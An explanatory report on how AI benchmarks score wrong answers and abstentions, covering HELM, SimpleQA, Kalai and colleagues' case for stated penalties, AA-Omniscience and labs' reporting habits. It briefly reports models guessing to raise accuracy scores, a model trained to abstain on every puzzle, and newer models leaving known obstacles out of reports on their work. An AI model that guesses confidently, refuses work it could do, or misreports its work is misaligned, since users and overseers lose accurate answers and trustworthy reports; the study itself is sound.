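*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), which Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford published in 2022, compared 30 models on seven kinds of measure, including accuracy, fairness and calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. HELM deliberately did not merge these measures into one number.

HELM's main calibration measure sorts a model's answers into ten groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps. If half of the answers have 90% confidence and 70% of those are right, and the other half have 60% confidence and 60% of those are right, the error is 10 percentage points. HELM found no simple relation between this error and accuracy. More accurate models were worse calibrated on one test of common sense but better calibrated on a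 test of science questions.

Calibration alone would make a poor headline metric. A model that is right 30% of the time and always gives 30% confidence has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence cannot help a user tell right answers from wrong ones. Brier made the same point in 1950, when he wrote that calibrated forecasts also had to use extreme probabilities often to be useful. His score accounts for both qualities.

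The Stanford team behind HELM controlled its own website but not what developers quoted. Calibration was also awkward to measure, because it required the probabilities a model assigns to its answers, which some companies do not release. In 2025 the team launched a new flagship leaderboard, HELM Capabilities, which ranked models by their average score on five tests and left calibration out of the ranking.

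### SimpleQA counts three kinds of response

OpenAI's SimpleQA, released in October 2024, needed only the text of a model's response. Jason Wei and colleagues described it in *Measuring Short-Form Factuality in Large Language Models*. It has 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single undisputed answer, which the question writers chose partly because GPT-4 models often got them wrong. A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. These are three of the first results, in percent:

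| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 9.2 | 44.8 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | 38.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 | 35.0 |

SimpleQA summarizes a model's results in a single number, the F-score. It is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly, an average that stays close to the lower of the two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave far fewer wrong answers than GPT-4o but still ranked below it on F-score.

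This follows from the formula for the F-score, 2C/(N + A), where C is the number of correct answers, A the number of attempts and N the number of questions. Attempting one more question adds 1 to A and, on average, p to C, where p is the probability of being right. This raises the expected score whenever p is greater than half the current F-score. For GPT-4o the break-even point was about 19%, so it could gain from answers that were four times as likely to be wrong as right. Even a nearly perfect model would gain from any answer that was more likely to be right than wrong. Wei and colleagues recognized that the F-score encourages guessing and mentioned a fixed deduction for wrong answers as an alternative.

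Developers could also ignore the F-score. Two months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek compared its V3 model with others on SimpleQA and reported only the percentage of questions each model answered correctly, which again counted an abstention the same as a mistake.

### Who controlled each score

| Score | Who could change it | Main cost of the change | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score for US rain forecasts | The Weather Bureau | Training forecasters and educating the public | Routine since the 1960s |
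| SAT deduction | The College Board | A break in the score scale | Removed in 2016 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | The benchmark's creators | Scores no longer comparable with the first version | Lasted as long as the benchmark |
| HELM calibration | The Stanford team | Access to models' probabilities | Left out of the later ranking |
| SimpleQA's three grades | OpenAI, but each developer chose what to quote | Almost nothing | Survived as a test, often reduced to accuracy |

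Being easy to adopt did not make a change last. SimpleQA was the easiest of these scores to adopt, but its treatment of abstention was also the easiest to drop, while the Weather Bureau needed months of practice before it issued probabilities across the country. Central authority helped, but it could also undo a change. The College Board removed a penalty for wrong answers nationwide with one decision.

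In question answering, abstention continued to count toward the headline score only where the benchmark's creators had built it into the main average. HELM and SimpleQA reported abstention separately, so developers could lead with accuracy without breaking any rule.

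## How accuracy-only scoring rewards guessing, and the proposal to state the penalty

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argued that measuring abstention separately would never be enough while the main benchmarks rewarded guessing. The paper, by three OpenAI researchers and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, proposed that the main benchmarks deduct points for wrong answers and state the penalty in each question. In April 2026, *Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), which added an experiment with four leading models.

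### Why guessing never loses

Suppose a model's best answer to a question has probability p of being right. Accuracy-only scoring gives one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, so the expected scores are:

- Answer: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p
- Abstain: 0

Under accuracy-only scoring, answering never scores worse than abstaining, and it scores better on average whenever the chance of being right is above zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the preprint, gives the example of a stranger's birthday, which a model has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that always guessed would average about 10 right answers and 3,640 wrong ones, and would still rank above a model that always abstained.

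This holds even when p is unknown. Kalai and colleagues prove that if every question has some answer the grader would accept and abstentions always score zero, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers. The proof doesn't cover SQuAD 2.0 because it gave full marks for abstaining on unanswerable questions.

More capable models will be uncertain less often, but accuracy-only scoring will still reward guessing when they are. Web search doesn't change this, because some facts, such as an unlisted birthday, aren't online.

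Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that models state with confidence, to both scoring and pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Kalai and Vempala had argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that a model that predicts text well should produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. Many facts follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't seen. Under simplifying assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. In a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala (2025) added that later training could in principle remove all these errors. But accuracy-only scoring discourages developers from teaching a model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing.

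### How a penalty sets the confidence threshold

Now suppose a wrong answer loses L points. The expected score for answering becomes:

p − L(1 − p) = (1 + L)p − L

The expected score for answering is above zero only if p is greater than the confidence threshold t, which equals L/(1 + L). A model gets the best expected score by answering when its chance of being right is above t and abstaining when it is below.

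| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score if 60% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The penalty for a threshold of 0.75 is 3, according to the preprint's formula, L = t/(1 − t), and the *Nature* article. The preprint mistakenly gives it as 2.

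This is Chow's rule for rejecting uncertain cases, with losses expressed as points. By the same formula, the SAT's old quarter-point deduction set the confidence threshold for answering at 0.25/1.25, or 20%.

A benchmark can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving t points for an abstention and none for a wrong answer. If t is 0.75, a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer 0. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3, so the two versions always rank models in the same order. Kalai and colleagues used the abstention reward in their experiment because they thought it was easier to understand.

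### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

OpenAI illustrates the problem with two of its own models on SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions. The last two columns show OpenAI's figures with a penalty applied, in points per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 | −201 |

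o4-mini beats GPT-5-thinking-mini by two points on accuracy, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer loses L points, GPT-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26L and o4-mini scores 24 − 75L, so GPT-5-thinking-mini leads whenever L is above 2/49, or about 0.04. A user would prefer o4-mini only if they thought a right answer did over 24 times as much good as a wrong one did harm.

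SimpleQA's own F-score already puts GPT-5-thinking-mini ahead, by 0.30 to 0.24. So a better metric was available, and the problem in this case was the habit of quoting accuracy. But neither model did well, since with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, both score less than the zero a model would get by never answering.

For the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues repeated the comparison and got somewhat different figures. GPT-5-mini, as they call the newer model, was right on 16.0% of questions and wrong on 20.8%, while o4-mini was right on 20.6% and wrong on 76.8%. The penalty for a wrong answer needed to reverse their ranking rises to 0.08, still tiny.

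They then told both models to make their best guess because wrong answers carried no penalty. GPT-5-mini moved ahead, answering 21.8% of questions correctly against o4-mini's 20.2%, so its earlier, lower accuracy had come from abstaining, not from knowing less. It had also chosen well when to abstain. When told to guess, it answered an additional 62% or so of the questions, but its share of right answers rose by only 6 points, which implies that it got roughly nine in ten of the extra questions wrong.

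### How popular benchmarks treat "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025 to find out how common accuracy-only scoring was. Nine gave no credit for abstaining, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which use multiple-choice questions; SWE-bench, which tests software repair; and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from dozens of fields. On SWE-bench, a model gets the same score for abstaining as for submitting a broken repair.

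The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades responses to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Even there, a response that admits not knowing may score lower than one with factual errors. The instructions assign 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations.

Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and two of the authors picked them. One of the four leaderboards is also no longer updated. But companies did announce scores on these benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues note that Google published Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and that OpenAI had published results on the same three.

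"Why Language Models Hallucinate" concludes that more hallucination tests will not solve the problem. According to the preprint, one test can be enough to fix a minor habit, such as starting too many responses with "Certainly", because dropping the word doesn't lower a model's other scores. But abstaining lowers a model's score on every accuracy benchmark, so a good hallucination test "has little effect against hundreds of traditional accuracy-based evals", as OpenAI puts it.

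A hypothetical example suggests that the effect of adding a test that penalizes wrong answers depends on the size of the penalty and on whether the test is counted in the overall score. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of every 100 questions and would guess right on one in five of the others. On an accuracy benchmark, it scores 60 if it abstains when unsure and 68 if it guesses. On a test that deducts 1 point for each wrong answer, it scores 60 if it abstains and 36 if it guesses. Averaged over nine accuracy benchmarks and one such test, guessing still scores higher, at 64.8 to 60. If the test deducts 3 points instead, guessing scores −28 on it, and the average for guessing falls to 58.4, below the 60 for abstaining.

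One separate test could therefore be enough if developers and leaderboards include it in the average score. Kalai and colleagues give brief evidence that they don't, citing the 2025 AI Index, an annual Stanford report, which found that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community".

### Open rubrics

The proposed remedy is to add an open rubric to existing benchmarks, meaning a line in each question that states how wrong answers and abstentions will be scored. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, the line might give those scores and add that the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. If wrong answers carry no penalty, the line would instead include an instruction to make a best guess.

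Evaluators had penalized wrong answers before, but usually without stating the penalty in the question. A model then can't adjust its caution to the penalty, so its rank depends partly on whether its developer happened to aim for the right level. If the question states the penalty, even an arbitrary one is fair, because models can adapt to it, as students adapt to the marking scheme printed on an exam.

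Evaluators can also ask the same questions at several penalties for wrong answers. A good model should abstain more as the penalty rises, and its answers should be right more often than the threshold requires. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration. Unlike HELM's calibration measure, it needs only the text of the responses.

### A consistency check on four models

To see how scoring affects a developer's choices, Kalai and colleagues asked which scores would favor adopting a simple method for reducing hallucinations. In this method, the model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and if not, it abstains.

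They tried this in February 2026 on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using all the SimpleQA questions. Each cell shows the average score without the check, then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, rubric not stated | L = 1, not stated | Accuracy, told to guess | L = 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
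| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers ordinary accuracy for every model, so a developer who wanted the highest accuracy would reject it. But it prevents many errors. Subtracting the scores shows that Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from 28% of questions to 9%, while its right answers fell from 71% to 61%. If a right answer earns one point, the check would raise the model's score under any penalty above about half a point per wrong answer.

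With an open rubric, the check raised every model's score at every penalty tested, including zero. This is weaker evidence for stating the penalty than it appears, for two reasons. At a penalty of 1, the check also raised all four models' scores when they weren't told about the penalty, and it raised three of them by more, so the penalty alone was enough to make the check worthwhile. At a penalty of zero, the researchers changed the procedure because a model told to guess has no reason to abstain. The model instead picked the better of its two answers, so the gain came from a second attempt rather than from abstaining.

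Stating the penalty improved the models' own decisions. Without the check, GPT-5's score at a penalty of 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the question mentioned the scoring, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22. Kalai and colleagues report that, in all cases but one, the models abstained more as the stated threshold increased. They still did not abstain enough, and at penalties of 3 and 9 all four models scored below zero without the check.

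The experiment shows which score would lead a developer to adopt the check if the developer cared only about that score. It can't show that any AI lab has rejected such a method to protect its accuracy score. In translation, Microsoft's records gave at least indirect evidence that developers had discarded good models because of BLEU. Kalai and colleagues offer no similar evidence about AI labs, although three of them have worked at OpenAI.

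Labs seem willing to accept some loss of accuracy. OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini after o4-mini, despite its lower accuracy on SimpleQA. Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third of the questions without being told to, and its accuracy was nine points lower than when it was told to guess. Accuracy was clearly not the only consideration, though perhaps neither company cared much about SimpleQA.

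### Most users never state a threshold

People who ask a chatbot for a film's release date don't state a scoring rule, so a model could learn to abstain when a question mentions a penalty and keep guessing in ordinary conversation. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests without a stated rubric are closer to real use.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured one model's default confidence threshold for answering. In 1,000 trials without a stated threshold, Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 39%. A model would behave this way if the penalty for a wrong answer were about 0.6 points, which is too low for medical questions and perhaps about right for trivia. An open-rubric benchmark would not measure this default.

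The preprint suggests that the threshold could go in the system message, the standing instructions that a company gives a model before the user types anything, so users wouldn't have to state it themselves. A pharmacy could ask for 95% confidence and a quiz app for 20%, if the model can follow such an instruction. Evaluators could also keep some tests without a stated rubric and choose penalties to suit each question, but then someone has to decide how harmful each mistake would be.

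### No single penalty suits every use

A wrong guess about an obscure acronym does little harm, while a wrong figure for an elevator's capacity could be dangerous. With an open rubric, evaluators don't have to settle on one penalty for a question, because they can ask the same question with several. But a headline metric has to be one number, so someone must choose a penalty or decide how to average over several, and that choice can change which model ranks first.

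Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) show how much in *Honesty over Accuracy*. They trained copies of a small model on competition mathematics, each with a different penalty for wrong answers. The last two columns give the points per question when each wrong answer in their results loses 1 point or 10 points.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
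| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost none | 0.77 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 0.60 | 0.35 |

Each version scores highest at the penalty it was trained for, and the first has the highest accuracy. The middle version looks like a sensible compromise, as it nearly halves the wrong answers and loses only one point of accuracy. It would score highest on a benchmark with a penalty of 1, and many users would prefer it. But no choice of the penalty L is neutral, including the zero that accuracy-only benchmarks use without stating it.

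### Whether models can follow a stated penalty

Under an open rubric, a model could lose points simply because it fails to act on the stated penalty. Kalai and colleagues think a good model should be able to act on it, just as a good student knows when to guess. Several experiments suggest that models often lack this ability.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told ten models they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models barely changed how often they abstained, even on Humanity's Last Exam, where they were usually wrong. Telling them to use their own confidence to decide made almost no difference.

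The researchers then decided for the models when to answer, keeping an answer only if the model's reported confidence was at least L/(1 + L). This raised every model's score on Humanity's Last Exam. At penalties of 10 or more, the average for DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode rose from −0.61 to −0.03, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. Its reported confidence was informative, but the model had not relied on it when choosing whether to answer. Even then, none of the ten models reached zero, because they still gave wrong answers with very high confidence.

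Mohamadi and colleagues got a similar result with 11 leading models on school mathematics, medical questions and graduate-level science. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions, whatever the penalty. This seems to conflict with the *Nature* experiment, in which models responded to the stated threshold, but the studies used different models, questions and instructions. SimpleQA tests isolated facts, and models may be better at detecting that they lack a fact, such as a date, than at detecting errors in their reasoning. All of these models predate the current generation.

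Training a model to follow a stated penalty is possible but proved difficult. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model with varying penalties in the prompt, its abstention rate moved by only 8 percentage points across the whole range, compared with 34 points across separately trained models. The researchers suggested that the changing penalties had acted partly as noise during training.

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced an earlier failure of this kind to a detail of the training method. The method has a model respond to the same question several times, then compares the rewards within that group. It subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose two of four responses are wrong and the other two abstain:

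| Penalty | Rewards | After subtracting the average and dividing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1, −1, 0, 0 | −1, −1, 1, 1 |
| 9 | −9, −9, 0, 0 | −1, −1, 1, 1 |

The division erases the difference between the two penalties, so the model can't learn from this group that one is nine times as large as the other. Only groups with right answers, wrong answers and abstentions preserve some of the difference, and these were rare.

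He and colleagues removed the division. Large penalties could then have dominated training, so they gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds, which doesn't change when answering is better than abstaining. The resulting model was small, with 4 billion parameters. As the threshold in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, its average abstention rate across eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%.

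This removes one technical objection, since a single model can learn to adjust its caution on request. It does not yet do so reliably, because 81% is well short of the 90% required at the highest threshold.

### Models may abstain too much

Training a model to avoid errors may make it useless. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model on logic puzzles with a penalty of 20 for wrong answers, it learned to abstain on all of them. Their mathematics model, trained with a penalty of 10, abstained on about a third of the problems, though results from the version trained without a penalty suggest it could have solved about three quarters of those. Abstaining that often is reasonable if a mistake is ten times as bad as a right answer is good, but it would frustrate a student checking homework.

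The scoring formula discourages needless caution. At a penalty of 1, a model that is 90% sure and abstains gives up an expected 0.8 points. But the formula can reward needless caution when models are overconfident and the penalty is high. In the *Nature* experiment, all four leading models scored above zero at a penalty of 1. At penalties of 3 and 9, a program that answered "I don't know" to every question, scoring zero, would have beaten all four unless they used the consistency check. Few developers would accept a leaderboard with that result as a guide to quality.

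An abstention also does less harm if another model can take over. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each mathematics problem to the most cautious model first and passed it to the next most cautious whenever a model abstained, ending with the one trained without a penalty. This got 90.0% right with an average of 1.58 attempts per problem, compared with 91.1% for taking the most common of 16 answers from the last model. Stopping before the last model gave 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, with the rest left unanswered, so it recovered nearly all of the coverage lost to abstention without most of the extra errors. A person could take over the remaining problems.

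### Answers that fit none of the three categories

Real responses often fall outside the three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know". A model may say "I would guess 1987, but check this", ask what the user meant, or give a decade instead of a year. Kalai and colleagues call their scheme a "false trichotomy" but defend it as better than the false dichotomy of right and wrong. The scheme also treats a date off by a day the same as one off by a century.

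The scheme works worst for long answers. The preprint suggests counting a response as an error if it contains any falsehood. Suppose a model writes a biography with 20 claims, each with an independent 98% chance of being right. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. At a penalty of 3, the model should refuse to write the biography, even though it would contain fewer than one mistake on average. Grading each claim separately would avoid this, but the grader would then have to decide what counts as a claim and how much each one matters.

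A benchmark could instead ask for a probability with every answer and score it the way Brier scored weather forecasts. This would give some credit for an honest "60% sure", and users could apply different confidence thresholds to the same response. The preprint's objection is that such answers can sound unnatural, as when a model gives someone's birthday with 1/365 certainty.

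## Which AI labs and leaderboards now count wrong answers

By December 2026, one prominent testing firm was deducting points for wrong answers, and Anthropic had published a score of the same kind. Labs still usually announced progress with accuracy scores. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, only one of the 40 results it published was a hallucination rate.

### How AA-Omniscience scores a model

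In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and ranks AI models, launched AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge whose main score falls with every wrong answer. Artificial Analysis (2025) made much the same argument against accuracy-only scoring as Kalai and colleagues, but limited it to facts, which a model should never make up. It considered attempts that might fail still useful in other work, such as coding a new feature.

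The original test had 6,000 questions in six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a group covering science, engineering and mathematics. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* explains that an automated agent built on a language model wrote them from academic and industry sources. Each response counts as correct, incorrect, partly correct or not attempted. The main score, which the firm now calls the net score, is:

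net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

The error penalty is 1, so answering raises a model's expected score whenever the model is more than 50% sure. A model scores zero if it always abstains or if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones.

The firm also publishes a hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current version, defines it as:

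hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, 10 wrong and 5 partly right, and abstains on 25. Its net score is 50. Its hallucination rate is 25%, because it gave wrong answers to 10 of the 40 questions it didn't get right. Only 13% of all its answers were wrong, since it attempted 75 questions. The hallucination rate leaves out the questions a model gets right, so a very knowledgeable model can have a high rate while making few mistakes overall.

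The rate would make a poor headline metric on its own, because a model that never answered would have a perfect 0%. In one set of results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, but it has only about a billion parameters, and nobody would choose so small a model for its knowledge. The net score avoids this problem because abstentions earn no points.

### The ranking depends on the number

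Three of the leading models in fall 2026 show how much the choice of score matters. Artificial Analysis published their net scores, and readers can use the definitions above to calculate figures it did not highlight. For example, Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. If a is its accuracy in percent, then a − 0.11 × (100 − a) = 54, so a is about 59.

| Model and effort setting | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
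|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 |

Ranking these models by accuracy reverses their order by net score. Claude Fable 5.1 got nine more questions right per hundred than Gemini 4 Carbon but gave over four times as many wrong answers. Gemini scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half a point.

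Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, had the lowest hallucination rate in these results, 4% at high effort. It did not make the top three on net score, so its net score was at most 46 and its accuracy at most about 48%. It avoided mistakes partly by leaving at least half of the questions without a full answer. It might be a better choice than Fable 5.1 for checking drug interactions, but not for playing a quiz game.

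*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, had a hallucination rate of 59% at maximum effort.

The firm is better known for its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests (nine in version 5.0) into one number. The Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 led its account of third-party results with the Index in *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, GPT-6.2 Astra 62, Gemini 4 Carbon 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 59. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked above Gemini 4 Carbon even though it was more than five times as likely to give a wrong answer when it lacked the right one.

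A broad index dilutes any penalty for guessing. If the net score were one of nine equally weighted parts, Gemini 4 Carbon's six-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5 would add only two thirds of a point to the gap between their totals. Such weighting is reasonable for summarizing a model that people use mostly for coding and office work, but it means a lab can gain little on the Index by making its model guess less.

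### What the labs publish

When Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, its headline figure for factual knowledge was accuracy on SimpleQA. Accuracy alone does not show how often a model abstains. Kalai and colleagues later tested the model on SimpleQA and found that it abstained on only about 1% of the questions.

Anthropic went further in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a technical report on the model's abilities and risks published with its release in early 2026. The card included a "net score", the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones, which is the same rule AA-Omniscience uses. For a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested errors of fact separately from errors about the user's input, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the card. The summary also lists calibration as part of what Anthropic means by honesty.

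OpenAI reports mistakes too, but its figures are hard to interpret. Nearly all the results in the tables of its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, are success rates or similar scores in areas such as coding, science and cybersecurity. The only hallucination figure, listed among the alignment results, comes from an internal benchmark. It is 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with no figures for other companies' models. The post gives no abstention rate and no score that combines right and wrong answers.

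This benchmark may measure how often a model makes false claims about what it can do, such as offering to send an email when it has no email access, rather than how well it knows facts. Elsewhere in the post, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra was a third as likely as GPT-5.6 Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities, and the benchmark figures, 4.2 and 12.2, have about the same ratio.

The figure also changed after publication. Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the post for the Fortune report *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was 4.2% in the first copies, 2% in a later copy that afternoon, and 4.2% again by the next day. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points". That much noise is normal for a score of 60%, but it is as large as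 Astra's whole hallucination rate. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that the system card did not even give the number of test items.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a different test in its section on hallucinations. The test uses ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI measures how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the flagged error. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, especially when it had little time to reason.

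These measurements are useful because they come from mistakes that bothered real users. But an error rate has the opposite fault to accuracy, since a model that declined to answer every flagged question would make no factual errors, and neither measurement would show that it had become useless. Reporting errors together with correct answers and abstentions, as OpenAI's own SimpleQA did in 2024, would solve this.

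OpenAI has made this kind of reporting routine. The contents list of the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October for GPT-6.1 Terra, has the same section on errors that users flagged. *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, OpenAI's launch post for two cheaper models, gives factuality its own heading. But *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the seven safety highlights of the GPT-6.2 system card, and none of them is about factual errors. The closest is an admission that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work.

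OpenAI also left out a favorable score that penalizes wrong answers. After its release, GPT-6 Astra had the highest net score on AA-Omniscience, 44, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's launch post omits that score but quotes Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2 to Fable 5.1's 65.7. OpenAI may not have had the AA-Omniscience result in time, but it was still editing the post a day later. If labs simply quoted whichever outside score made them look best, OpenAI would probably have added the net score.

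### Humanity's Last Exam and its second number

The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions. They ask models to state their confidence in each answer and, alongside accuracy, publish a calibration error that could expose overconfidence.

OpenAI's launch table repeats only the accuracy scores. With access to tools such as web search, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2%, compared with 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1, 63.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 63.6% for Claude Opus 5. The three Claude models are within 1.5 percentage points of one another, so a large difference in calibration could easily matter more than the difference in accuracy to someone choosing among them.

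OpenAI reported the benchmark's familiar number and left out its calibration measure, much as DeepSeek quoted only accuracy on SimpleQA. Difficulty does not explain the omission, because this measure, unlike HELM's, needs only a stated confidence, which any lab can collect by adding a line to the prompt. Nor does a poor showing explain it, since OpenAI published a result that put its own model last of the four.

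Labs may also hesitate to lead with calibration error because, as with HELM's measure, it means little without accuracy beside it. If a launch table has room for only one number per model and benchmark, labs will favor accuracy.

### New questions, old scoring

The labs hold on to accuracy even though they readily change benchmarks. They replace test sets so often that few last as long as BLEU did. For instance, OpenAI has dropped SWE-bench Verified, a widely quoted test of software repair, and its coding results for GPT-6 Astra use newer tests such as DeepSWE and FrontierCode.

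ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, so the test could no longer show further improvement. OpenAI also noted concerns that models might have seen the old flaws in training. It therefore built a second version from flaws that had come to light in the previous three months.

| Model | ExploitBench | New version (June–August 2026) |
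|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |

The new version has much harder questions and separates the two models better, but OpenAI reported the same metric as before, how often each model succeeded.

OpenAI gave similar reasons for other changes in the GPT-6 Astra system card. It retired two tests of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions try to hijack a model, because recent models had "saturated" them by scoring near the maximum. It also advised researchers to move from HealthBench, a medical test little more than a year old, to HealthBench Professional. Scores on the older test were nearing the point where differences between the best models would be mostly noise, and scores on the newer one had better predicted improvements on OpenAI's other tests.

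Artificial Analysis also replaces questions. In October 2026 it removed the saturated questions from AA-Omniscience, which lowered most models' net scores, and published a chart of old and new scores so that readers would not mistake the lower scores for a decline in performance. It now offers a refined 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam.

Translation researchers who dropped BLEU could no longer compare their results with years of earlier papers, which explains fairly well why the metric lasted. This is a weaker explanation for AI labs, because they already give up old comparisons several times a year when they move to new tests. They have to rerun older models on each new test anyway, so they could change the scoring rule at the same time with almost no extra work.

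OpenAI has in fact changed a scoring rule when it saw that models could exploit it. Longer answers tend to score higher on HealthBench, because they have more chances to include something the grader is looking for. OpenAI therefore deducts points for length. On HealthBench Professional, an answer of 2,000 characters gets no adjustment, and each additional 500 characters costs 1.47 points. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so its score falls by:

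1.47 × (3,185 − 2,000) / 500 = 3.5 points

The adjustment lowers GPT-6 Astra's score from 68.2 to 64.7. OpenAI put the adjusted score in its launch table and applied the same adjustment to Anthropic's models. A lab can therefore lead with a score that includes a penalty, even one that lowers its own result. However, the adjustment also made OpenAI's improvement over GPT-5.5 look larger. GPT-5.5 wrote longer answers and lost 5.4 points, so GPT-6 Astra's lead over it grew from 11.0 points to 12.9. OpenAI also doesn't tell the models about the penalty, whereas an open rubric would state it in every question.

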